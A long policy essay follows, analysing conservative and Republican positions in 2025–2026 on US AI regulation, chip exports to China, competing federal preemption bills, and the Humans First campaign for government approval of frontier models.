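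People also move from government to think tanks. Faulkender was an assistant secretary of the Treasury from 2019 to 2021, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Announces Michael Faulkender as Chief Economist*. Former officials like him and Ball know how an agency works and whom to call there.

Heritage has supplied people and plans to Republican presidents since Ronald Reagan. For Trump's second term, its Project 2025 combined a policy book of about 900 pages with a database of possible appointees. Trump disowned the project during the 2024 campaign but later gave several of its contributors senior jobs. Brendan Carr, who wrote the book's chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became the commission's chairman. In the December 2025 order, Trump asked him to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. Carr was already a commissioner when he wrote the chapter,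 so Heritage deserves little credit for his career.

The evidence that either group has drafted AI policy is weaker. When the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026, Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI: National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance*, said that they included "America First recommendations". AFPI's proposals overlap with the White House's, especially on children. But AFPI had organized its December advice around priorities in Trump's order, and the White House was working from the same order, so they could have arrived at similar proposals separately.

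AFPI's work for Congress is easier to document. In April 2026 Mahmood gave the House committee on China written testimony about how Chinese companies copy and steal American AI. AFPI released a brief on the same subject on the day of the hearing. Such testimony gives congressional staff research and language they can put into a bill, though it does not prove they used any.

AFPI is especially good at presenting restrictions as part of the president's program. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI, which gave "human flourishing" as one purpose of American dominance. Thayer quotes the phrase at the start of his paper and derives age checks, antitrust enforcement and parental controls from it. He also praises a White House pledge in which several technology companies voluntarily promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need, then adds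 that it "should be mandatory by law".

AFPI also presents security safeguards as a way to speed up AI adoption. Its *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) argues that businesses and agencies are delaying their use of AI agents because agents are hard to control. The argument is sensible where customers bear the risk themselves. It is weaker when an agent harms strangers, as in the cyberattacks AFPI later described, because the customer may have little reason to wait for a safer product.

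### Selling advanced chips to China

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Many Republicans objected, including some who support almost all of his other AI policies.

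Those who favor chip sales to China want foreign developers to keep relying on American technology. *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, argued that the American lead depends on whether the world keeps building on American products or adopts rival ones. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia chips write their software for them, and switching later is expensive. If Washington bans sales, the money goes to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can use it to develop better chips and then compete with Nvidia in other countries.

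Opponents reply that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that export controls were important to preserving the American advantage. The same month, hawkish groups asked congressional leaders to put five AI export measures into the annual defense bill, in *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), from FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a foreign policy think tank. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said America cannot win "if we equip our adversary with our most valuable technology", according to FDD Action (2026).

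The effect of a ban on chip sales largely depends on how soon China can make comparable chips in large numbers. If it can do so within a year or two, a ban costs American companies a great deal and delays China only briefly. If it needs much longer, each imported chip gives Chinese developers computing power they could not have obtained at home. Opponents of sales therefore also want to keep chipmaking machines out of China, to prolong the shortage. Supporters of sales can support the same ban on machines, since it would keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia.

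Republican critics of the sales also differ over how strict to be. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States should refuse to sell to Chinese "military end-users or other nefarious end-users". Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted a "red line" against ever sending American AI chips to China, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Mast's rule would allow more trade, but officials would have to know who is using each chip, and Beijing encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military.

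AFPI has moved toward stricter export controls. Its November 2025 agenda called for a global ban on exports to China of key chipmaking equipment, but not of finished chips. In May 2026 Mahmood also wanted stronger controls on chips and cloud computing. A September op-ed from AFPI complained that powerful AI chips were "moving into China again". It blamed Europe in its title, "Europe's digital agenda is a gift to China", although Trump had approved sales of the H200.

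Heritage's publications and its lobbying treat chip sales to China differently. Swanson and Richards discuss the country's dependence on chips from Taiwan and doubt that large subsidies are the answer, but they don't address sales to China. Heritage Action has backed curbs on those sales. Humans First, a group much more hostile to the AI industry, also included export controls in its October platform, according to Gold (2026) in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

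### Does access moderate their demands?

AFPI asks for less than Hawley on frontier models, possibly because it is close to Trump. When Trump's June order made government testing voluntary, Mahmood (2026) commended him the same day in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* and offered to help build the testing program. A more independent group might have pointed out that a company with a dangerous model could decline to take part. Three months later, Faulkender relied on existing authorities, which also suited a White House that did not want new regulation.

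AFPI had never asked for mandatory testing, and its first agenda, published about six months before the June order, already called for CAISI's guidance to be voluntary. It had not withdrawn any demand to please the president, and its caution may reflect what its staff believe. Presidents also tend to listen to groups that already agree with them, so moderate demands may lead to access as well as result from it.

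Chip controls are a better test of whether access simply made AFPI compliant, because AFPI and the administration disagreed about them. AFPI asked for tighter controls after Trump had loosened them, though it avoided criticizing him. It has also called for age verification, compulsory disclosure and binding rules on data center costs while continuing to praise his leadership. Access seems to have affected AFPI's tone, and perhaps its choice of voluntary methods for frontier models, more than the range of subjects on which it wants rules.

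Heritage's Swanson and Richards asked for fewer new rules than AFPI did, but they were willing to criticize the administration over Anthropic. Their reluctance therefore looks more like an old free-market distrust of regulation than a wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

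## Marsha Blackburn's proposal for one national AI law

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of position helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, released a 291-page discussion draft of a national AI law on March 18, 2026. It is called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an acronym whose full form includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". She circulated the draft for comment before introducing a bill.

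Blackburn had worked with the White House on the text and hoped to lead the Senate's work on AI, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Her obvious rival for that role was Cruz. She had criticized him and others for wanting to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it, as Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted.

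### The trade

Under Blackburn's proposal, states would give up some power over AI so that companies could follow one set of rules instead of fifty. In exchange, companies would accept federal duties they do not have now. Companies would spend less on lawyers and could sell the same product everywhere, and families in states that have never regulated chatbots would gain protection.

How fair the proposal is to the states depends on how closely the federal duties match the state laws they replace. A federal ban on sexual chatbots for children does little to make up for the loss of a state law on frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers "one-to-one preemption" a reasonable compromise, under which Congress would override state laws on a subject only where it supplied comparable federal rules. Charlie Bullock is one of the two LawAI lawyers who found the flaw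 in Blackburn's 2025 deal with Cruz.

In her announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn contrasted her plan with "AI amnesty" and credited Trump with asking Congress for federal protections instead. The credit was generous, since Trump had backed the attempt to add a moratorium to the defense bill four months earlier.

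### Duties toward users and children

The draft has 17 titles, many of them bills that Blackburn or her colleagues had already written. Blackburn starts from product safety, arguing in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the makers of planes and coffee pots must prevent foreseeable harm to their customers and that Big Tech is the one exception. Title I would put chatbot developers under a similar duty and have the Federal Trade Commission write minimum safeguards. But courts would have more trouble deciding which harms a developer should have foreseen from a chatbot than from a coffee pot, because a chatbot answers whatever people ask it.

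The draft includes Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect users under 17, and Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not licensed professionals and issue reminders every 30 minutes, according to MeriTalk.

Title VII would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private citizens sue developers whose AI systems cause harm, on grounds such as negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The harms include physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If a clinic retrained a chatbot on its own records and the chatbot then recommended a dangerous dose, an injured patient could sue the clinic as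 if it had developed the system, because it had substantially modified it. The patient could also sue the original developer if the original design contributed to the harm. Terms of service that waived the right to sue would not protect the clinic or the developer.

The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, a change that reaches far beyond AI.

### Creators, political bias and frontier models

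AI companies train their models on enormous numbers of books, songs and articles, and many argue that this is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Title XV would declare that this training is not fair use, so companies would need licenses for copyrighted material. Another title would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. A third would give people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance, with damages of up to $750,000 per work.

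To protect conservatives, Blackburn would require outside auditors to check high-risk AI systems every year for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Her earlier summary of the bill defined such systems largely by their use in areas like hiring, schools and policing. If the March text keeps that definition, the audits could miss the ordinary chatbots whose political answers draw the most complaints from conservatives. The draft would also write into law Trump's order that federal agencies buy only ideologically neutral language models.

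On frontier models, Blackburn adopted Hawley's Energy Department testing program almost unchanged, including its computing threshold and minimum fines.

Blackburn's first plan, which her office summarized in December 2025, would also have required large developers to manage catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports about their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Her office's March summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, includes neither these requirements nor the override.

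### Which state laws would survive

Most state laws would stay in force under Blackburn's March draft. It would not preempt any "generally applicable" law, which ordinarily means one that covers everyone, such as a ban on fraud. Each title sets its own rule for other state laws. States could pass stronger protections for children than the federal ones. The rules on digital copies would displace state lawsuits on the same subject, but an exception for existing laws would probably save Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

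The meaning of "generally applicable" is uncertain. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) found little case law on how the phrase applies to AI and expected courts to take years to settle it. A law written only for AI developers may well fail the test. That would not make the law invalid, because the clause only lists which laws are safe from preemption. A company challenging the law would still have to find another part of the act that overrode or conflicted with it.

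The bill would therefore leave most state laws in place, despite its name and Blackburn's talk of "one rulebook." Companies would have to obey those laws while taking on many new federal duties. Barnes & Thornburg warned clients not to assume that they could end their state compliance programs.

### Who supports it

In April, *What They Are Saying* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) listed 22 organizations that supported the proposal. Ten represent creators or copyright owners, including the Recording Industry Association of America, the Motion Picture Association and the Nashville Songwriters Association International. The proposal would give them more bargaining power with AI companies, which could no longer rely on fair use, and new ways to fight voice clones and deepfakes.

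Blackburn's bill would enact the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress has repeatedly failed to pass despite support from child safety campaigners such as Maurine Molak of ParentsSOS. Molak's 16-year-old son died after relentless online bullying. The Alliance for a Better Future, whose founders first came together over preemption, praised the bill for handling that issue carefully.

The proposal appeals to AI safety groups mainly because of its testing provisions. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, which works on risks from superintelligence, welcomed the plan to collect data on loss of control. Safety groups have few natural allies among songwriters, but a large package lets each support what the other wants. Some safety groups were cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on testing and workers a "strong starting point", and Encode praised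 Blackburn's engagement with national security more than any particular rule.

The bill would give Mike Davis political bias audits and limits on Big Tech. He had promoted the same "four Cs" as Blackburn: children, creators, conservatives and communities. Davis called the bill "a major MAGA victory" and said it would carry out Trump's plan to end the patchwork of state laws, but the March text does little to end it.

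Copyright is a weak point for the coalition. Trump has suggested that paying for every training source might be "not doable", according to *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aspires to Unify U.S. Tech Strategy*. If Blackburn dropped the fair use provision to win his support, nearly half the listed organizations would lose one of their main reasons to back the bill.

### The White House framework

On March 20, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House sent Congress a four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes the framework's call for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones".

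The framework has seven parts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Blackburn says her bill would achieve the framework's "six key objectives", which cover children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and workers. Her bill does least on the seventh part, preemption.

The White House would override state laws that impose "undue burdens". It would also stop states from regulating AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. States could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws and zoning powers, and could set rules for their own use of AI.

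Companies would have far fewer obligations under the White House framework than under Blackburn's plan. They would have to give parents controls over privacy and screen time, use reasonable methods to establish users' ages, and reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House believes that training on copyrighted works is legal and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also opposes creating a new AI regulator. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) points out that the White House cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability. Blackburn's duty of care and long list of harms are good examples of what it warns against.

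### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft on June 4, with two more sponsors from each party. It comes closer than Blackburn's or the White House's plan to replacing state rules with comparable federal ones, at least on frontier models. Large developers would have to follow the catastrophic-risk plans they publish and hire private auditors, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether the plans were adequate. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident put lives in immediate danger. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to Trahan's office in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026).

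In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people and companies use AI after its release, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal safety rules.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no chapter on protecting children. The draft would do more for workers, by requiring employers that announce mass layoffs to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate what share of the job losses it caused.

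| | TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (March draft) | White House framework | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Limited, and varies by title | Broad, including all state rules on AI development | State laws on model development, for three years |
| Testing | Mandatory Energy Department testing before release | No mandatory testing | Mandatory private audits; voluntary government testing |
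| Enforcement | Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private lawsuits; at least $1 million a day for refusing testing | Existing agencies | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day |
| Children | No AI companions for minors; age verification; states may go further | Parental controls and age assurance; general state protections survive | No dedicated rules; some state chatbot laws at risk |

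### A state safety-report law under each plan

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Suppose Congress enacted one of the three plans and an AI company asked a court to block California's requirement.

The White House framework would almost certainly preempt the law, because it regulates AI development, is not a general law, and fits none of the exceptions. California might argue that publishing a report is not an undue burden, but that would not overcome the separate recommendation that states not regulate AI development at all. The framework includes no federal safety report to replace California's.

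The Great American AI Act would also displace SB 53, but only for three years, and would put a very similar federal duty in its place. Trahan's office calls this "federalizing" the law. California could argue that a report published at release concerns deployment, but the draft counts safety evaluations before release as part of development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three state laws.

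The federal version would be stronger in one respect, because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the reports. Bullock notes that xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. But the draft would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws require reports from frontier developers of any size, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A startup with $20 million in revenue and billions from investors could train a frontier model without having to file a report with anyone.

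Blackburn's March draft would probably leave California's SB 53 in force, and it is now the only one of the three bills that would. No title in the draft expressly overrides state laws on frontier safety, and a company could easily publish a report in California and also submit its model to the Energy Department. Her December plan would have overridden SB 53 and replaced it with federal transparency reports.

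### Free-market objections

Free-market conservatives object that Blackburn has put Trump's name on a bill he would not have written. The law firm Jones Walker found that her December version would create "multiple overlapping regulatory regimes". The March draft dropped some of these regimes but kept most of the duties that companies fear. Alston & Bird identified copyright, developer liability and Section 230 as the main differences from the White House framework. Those provisions could cost AI companies more than almost anything else in the bill.

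Blackburn can reply that liability is an old conservative alternative to regulation because it lets companies release products without an official's permission. This is a good defense of lawsuits over physical injury, but it is less persuasive for psychological anguish, which is hard to measure and could follow from almost any unpleasant conversation. A large company can insure itself against such claims or settle them, while a small competitor may decide not to release its product.

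Another objection concerns China. *Is Congress Undermining Trump's AI Agenda?* (2026), a Daily Signal opinion article, argues that adoption will decide which country wins the AI race. If so, a law that makes American businesses nervous about using AI could help Beijing. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports Blackburn's draft, also thinks adoption matters, but he expects clear rules to make the public more willing to adopt AI. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the rule. A ban on AI companions for children, for example, is unlikely to slow a factory's use of AI.

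### Defending state authority

The New American, a magazine well to the right of most Republicans, objected to both Blackburn and the White House. It complained that Blackburn treats regulation by states as "chaos" and regulation by Washington as unity. That is a fair criticism of her bill's title, but the text leaves the states most of their power, so the objection applies much more strongly to the White House framework.

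The Great American AI Act is harder to judge. Its sponsors can say that the preemption would expire after three years and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new rules. But attorneys general could enforce only the safety rules Congress wrote, and technology may change a great deal in that time. Bullock thinks the draft is the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because he worries it would block stronger state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

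Bullock also expects the draft to preempt more state laws than its wording suggests. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks this puts child safety laws such as Idaho's in doubt. He is almost certain that the draft would preempt Texas's AI law, which forbids developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Conservatives who want to stop California from regulating AI would also lose laws that Republican states have passed.

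Federal rulemaking is the best reason to accept some of this loss. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but lets the companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license. Bullock would keep these powers but narrow the preemption, so that the federal protections gained would more closely match the state protections lost.

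### In December 2026

Congress had enacted none of the three plans by early December. The White House framework remained a set of recommendations. The GUARD Act, the part of Blackburn's package that had made the most progress, advanced as a separate bill. The Washington Examiner reported that groups from industry, civil society and labor opposed the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan carried their work into the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

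Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar discussed a different version of the trade in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by the middle of the month and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

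Any trade made after early January will have to pass a Democratic Congress. The Democratic House AI Commission has complained that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Its members are likely to demand more from AI companies before agreeing to override any state laws.

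## Humans First and the call for government approval of new models

Under Hawley's and Blackburn's plans, companies would have to submit their largest models for federal testing but could then release them whatever the tests found. Humans First, a group led by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, wants the government to be able to block their release. In May 2026, the group sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 of his allies, asking him to require federal approval of the most powerful models. Critics on the right say the group is a front for effective altruist donors.

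### How a cross-party group became conservative

Humans First began holding public meetings in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement. About 75 people came to one in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. One organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Another, Alexander McCoy, had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The group's best-known conservative was Joe Allen, who later argued against AI in the Dallas debate. Kremer was already director of conservative coalitions.

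The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from "Big AI". Spitfire News, whose reporter attended the Manhattan meeting, described a list of 11 companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. In Florida, Humans First supported a DeSantis bill that would have required children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a companion chatbot. The state senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to hold a vote. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

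A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the cross-party version had been "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked in different ways.

Her explanation is believable, and the differences went beyond language. Nearly everyone in the Manhattan audience was worried about mass surveillance, while the Florida bill would probably have made companies check their users' ages. Choosing the right also made tactical sense, because a conservative group was more likely to get a hearing while Republicans were in power.

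Kremer knew that audience well. She co-founded Women for Trump and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, but did not take part in the attack, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. She began an April 2026 op-ed in The Washington Times by complaining that the billionaires who had once silenced Trump and his supporters online now claimed to speak for them. She then turned to data centers, lost jobs and children who had killed themselves after chatbots manipulated them. She also wrote that cyberattacks, terrorism and loss of control of AI "threaten human extinction", a danger that most Republican critics of the industry seldom mentioned.

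### The May letter

Humans First sent its letter to Trump on May 15. Besides Bannon and Kremer, the signers included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. About three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, so they made up more than half the list.

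In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, the signers wrote that frontier AI could endanger cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and national defense. They also mentioned children and workers, but gave more space to national security. This emphasis suited a letter to a president, who has far more power over security than over family life or hiring. It also let them present regulation as a form of national strength, because they defined "America First" as keeping the country strong and secure and putting the safety of Americans first.

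The signers combined this patriotic appeal with distrust of the industry. They called the people who run it "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and said the country could not trust AI companies "to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Several companies had just agreed to give the government early access to their models, but the signers plainly did not think a voluntary arrangement was enough.

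The officials who approved models would also be unelected. Voters can at least replace the president who appoints them, but conservatives who distrust the federal bureaucracy may not find that reassuring. The inclusion of "election integrity" gives them a specific reason to worry. Republicans usually use the phrase to mean preventing voter fraud, but a later administration could use it to hold back a model it accused of spreading political misinformation.

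The signers asked Trump to act by executive order. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reports that even officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. Trump's order in June made testing voluntary. Kremer still claimed the order as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. An executive order would have been a weak legal basis for a general approval system, because no existing statute clearly provides for one.

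Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, was unsure whether the letter alone would change anything. He thought the coalition behind it might achieve more by working in the states, funding candidates and talking to church groups.

### What approval adds to testing

Under Hawley's bill, the developer decides what to do with the test results. In the plan that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar discussed in September, officials could block an unsafe release, but a company would not necessarily need their consent first. An approval rule would keep a model off the market until the agency approved it, even if the agency was short of staff or could not reach a decision.

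The signers compared frontier AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government strictly controls. Aviation is the more useful comparison. American regulators expect an airliner's designers to show that a catastrophic system failure will happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with tests of individual parts and decades of flight records. Nobody can similarly calculate how likely a new model is to help someone make a biological weapon, because that also depends on the person's skill and equipment.

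The approving agency would therefore need a cruder standard. It might ask whether novices who use the model do much better at laboratory tasks than novices who use a search engine. It would still have to decide how large an advantage would disqualify a model.

Congress would also have to define which models need approval. The letter's phrase "potentially dangerous" is not enough, because finding out whether a model is dangerous often requires testing it. A computing threshold like Hawley's is clearer but would miss efficiently trained models. Companies update their models frequently, so the law would also need a rule for when a new version requires a new approval.

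Choosing the agency is another problem. In a May letter to the White House, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation called for Congress to create a dedicated agency with enough technical talent. Until then, it wanted the administration to rely on CAISI, at least as a technical adviser.

Test errors would do more harm if models needed government approval than if the law required only testing. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which ten are dangerous, and the tests judge dangerous and safe models correctly 90 percent of the time. The tests would flag nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, and would miss one dangerous model. Under a testing law, the nine safe models would get bad reports. If an agency based approval on the tests, those nine models would be kept off the market, and the missed dangerous model would go on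 sale with the government's endorsement. But approval would also keep nine dangerous models from the public, while a testing law would let the companies that built them decide whether to release them.

The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while Mahmood estimates that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in about three. If reviewing an AI model took as long as reviewing a drug, a similar model could become available from a developer outside American control before the review ended. Deadlines would therefore be important, but they would help only if Congress also decided what happens when the reviewing agency misses them.

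Some harms appear only after release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) criticized plans that concentrated on laboratory tests of frontier models, and cited CAISI's own view that monitoring models in use is crucial. An approval system would therefore need the power to withdraw approval. That could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers but not for an open-weight model, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models.

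The government can also come close to requiring approval without calling it that. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the administration's "voluntary" reviews as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company that might lose its foreign customers has a strong reason to wait for the government's consent. Such pressure is faster than passing a law, but it leaves companies less certain about what officials want and how to challenge them.

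### The October platform

Humans First published its "America First AI Policy" in mid-October, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. In Semafor, Gold highlighted the platform's export controls and visa restrictions.

Export controls help answer the objection that requiring approval for American models would let China win. American companies would lose some of their lead while they waited for approval, but denying advanced chips to Chinese developers could preserve that lead. Kremer had raised chip sales more combatively in April, when she accused billionaires of wanting to sell chips to China while warning that regulation would help it. That is a fair complaint about Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but not about the pro-AI think tanks that oppose the sales.

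Visa restrictions could serve two purposes. Congress might want to keep foreign spies out of AI companies, which would call for limits on people from particular countries or in particular jobs. Or it might want companies to hire Americans, which would call for limits on foreign workers generally. Populists tend to support both goals, but hiring Americans has little to do with the dangers described in the May letter.

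Either kind of restriction could weaken the American lead that export controls are meant to protect. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, and some of those the country turned away would work for foreign competitors. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) proposed a narrower approach in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, under which American AI companies would vet staff according to the risk they pose and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Vetting will miss some spies. A ban on hiring from China would keep out more of the spies who are Chinese nationals, but it would do nothing about Americans recruited by the Chinese government.

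### The charge that Humans First is a front

David Sacks was already claiming in 2025 that Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had funded a campaign to frighten the public about AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2025). The gap is real, but it is weak evidence of one grantmaker's influence because the two countries differ in so many ways.

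In March 2026, while Humans First was still openly cross-party, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called it a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had built to sell AI regulation to conservatives. His essay, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, appeared in The Dossier. Sacks shared it during the Manhattan meeting, in a post that drew over 21 million views.

Much of Schachtel's account of the group's origin is well documented. He named two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the people who incorporated Humans First. According to Curtis, Fox News found Center staff listed in the incorporation records as the group's first employees. Ornstein told NBC News that the Center had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay once it had raised donations. Schachtel also reported that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient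 Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the Center by the time she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. She also said he had not donated to the Center for several years. Her denial is consistent with the records, because the loan came from the Center rather than from Moskovitz. But his earlier grants helped build the Center, so he is indirectly connected to Humans First.

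Schachtel's claims about motive go beyond this evidence. He inferred that the founders recruited conservatives as a disguise and that the aim was to control what AI may say. Allen denied that anyone had "head-hunted and stooged" him, and the Center said the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. The group was also an unlikely disguise at first, since Harris and Sunrise Movement veterans spoke at its meetings and told reporters about the Center's support. Its pledge asked politicians to refuse money from Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism.

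The change to a conservative label a month later fits Schachtel's theory better. He argues that nobody can change an authentic movement's ideology, but "you can change the wrapper on a product." The change also fits Kremer's simpler explanation that the coalition did not work. Visa restrictions count somewhat against Schachtel's theory, because Coefficient Giving has funded groups that want more skilled immigration.

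The group's summer protests gave critics more to cite against it. It called a national day of action against data centers for July 18, targeting 120 projects in 37 states, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party organized one protest, and people at a California protest carried signs against immigration enforcement. Fox News found small crowds in footage from five of the events. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* had already accused the group of using a leftist network to organize its protests.

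These reports undermine the claim that the protests were a conservative revolt, but they don't show that donors directed the protests. Many people on the left also dislike data centers, and a group that lets local volunteers organize will attract some of them. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Humans First spokesman Chris Barron replied that Trump's movement had also grown by converting people into Republican voters. His answer is in some tension with Kremer's view that left and right cannot work together.

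*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the dispute became part of a larger campaign in September, when the administration was using memes to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

### What the $5.9 billion counts

The largest figure in this dispute comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group. The group calculated that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion. Most of the $43 billion in the title consists of pledges for the future.

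Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds, and not all of them were for AI. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare among the organization's causes. Political giving makes up $611 million, about a tenth of the total. The Bull Moose Project also counts donors such as Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI who is generally optimistic about AI, so not all of the political money came from people who want strict safeguards.

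The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, nevertheless described the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". He also says in his announcement, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, that 99.8 percent of political donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats. The summary of the longer report applies the same percentage to the entire $611 million. Both statements could be true, but they describe different groups of donors.

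The total is good evidence that wealthy people with ties to effective altruism give mostly to Democrats when they give to politicians. It does not measure spending on AI policy or the amount that reached Humans First. The $12 million that Schachtel traced to the Center for AI Safety is about 0.2 percent of the total, and Humans First was only one of the Center's projects.

### Whether the origin matters

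Government testers can check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of who organized a letter about it, and critics can judge an approval rule by its text. Schachtel's warning about censorship also deserves an answer on its merits, even though Sacks, a technology investor, helped to spread it. A good answer would be a law that limits the approval review to specific dangers and forbids officials to consider a model's political views.

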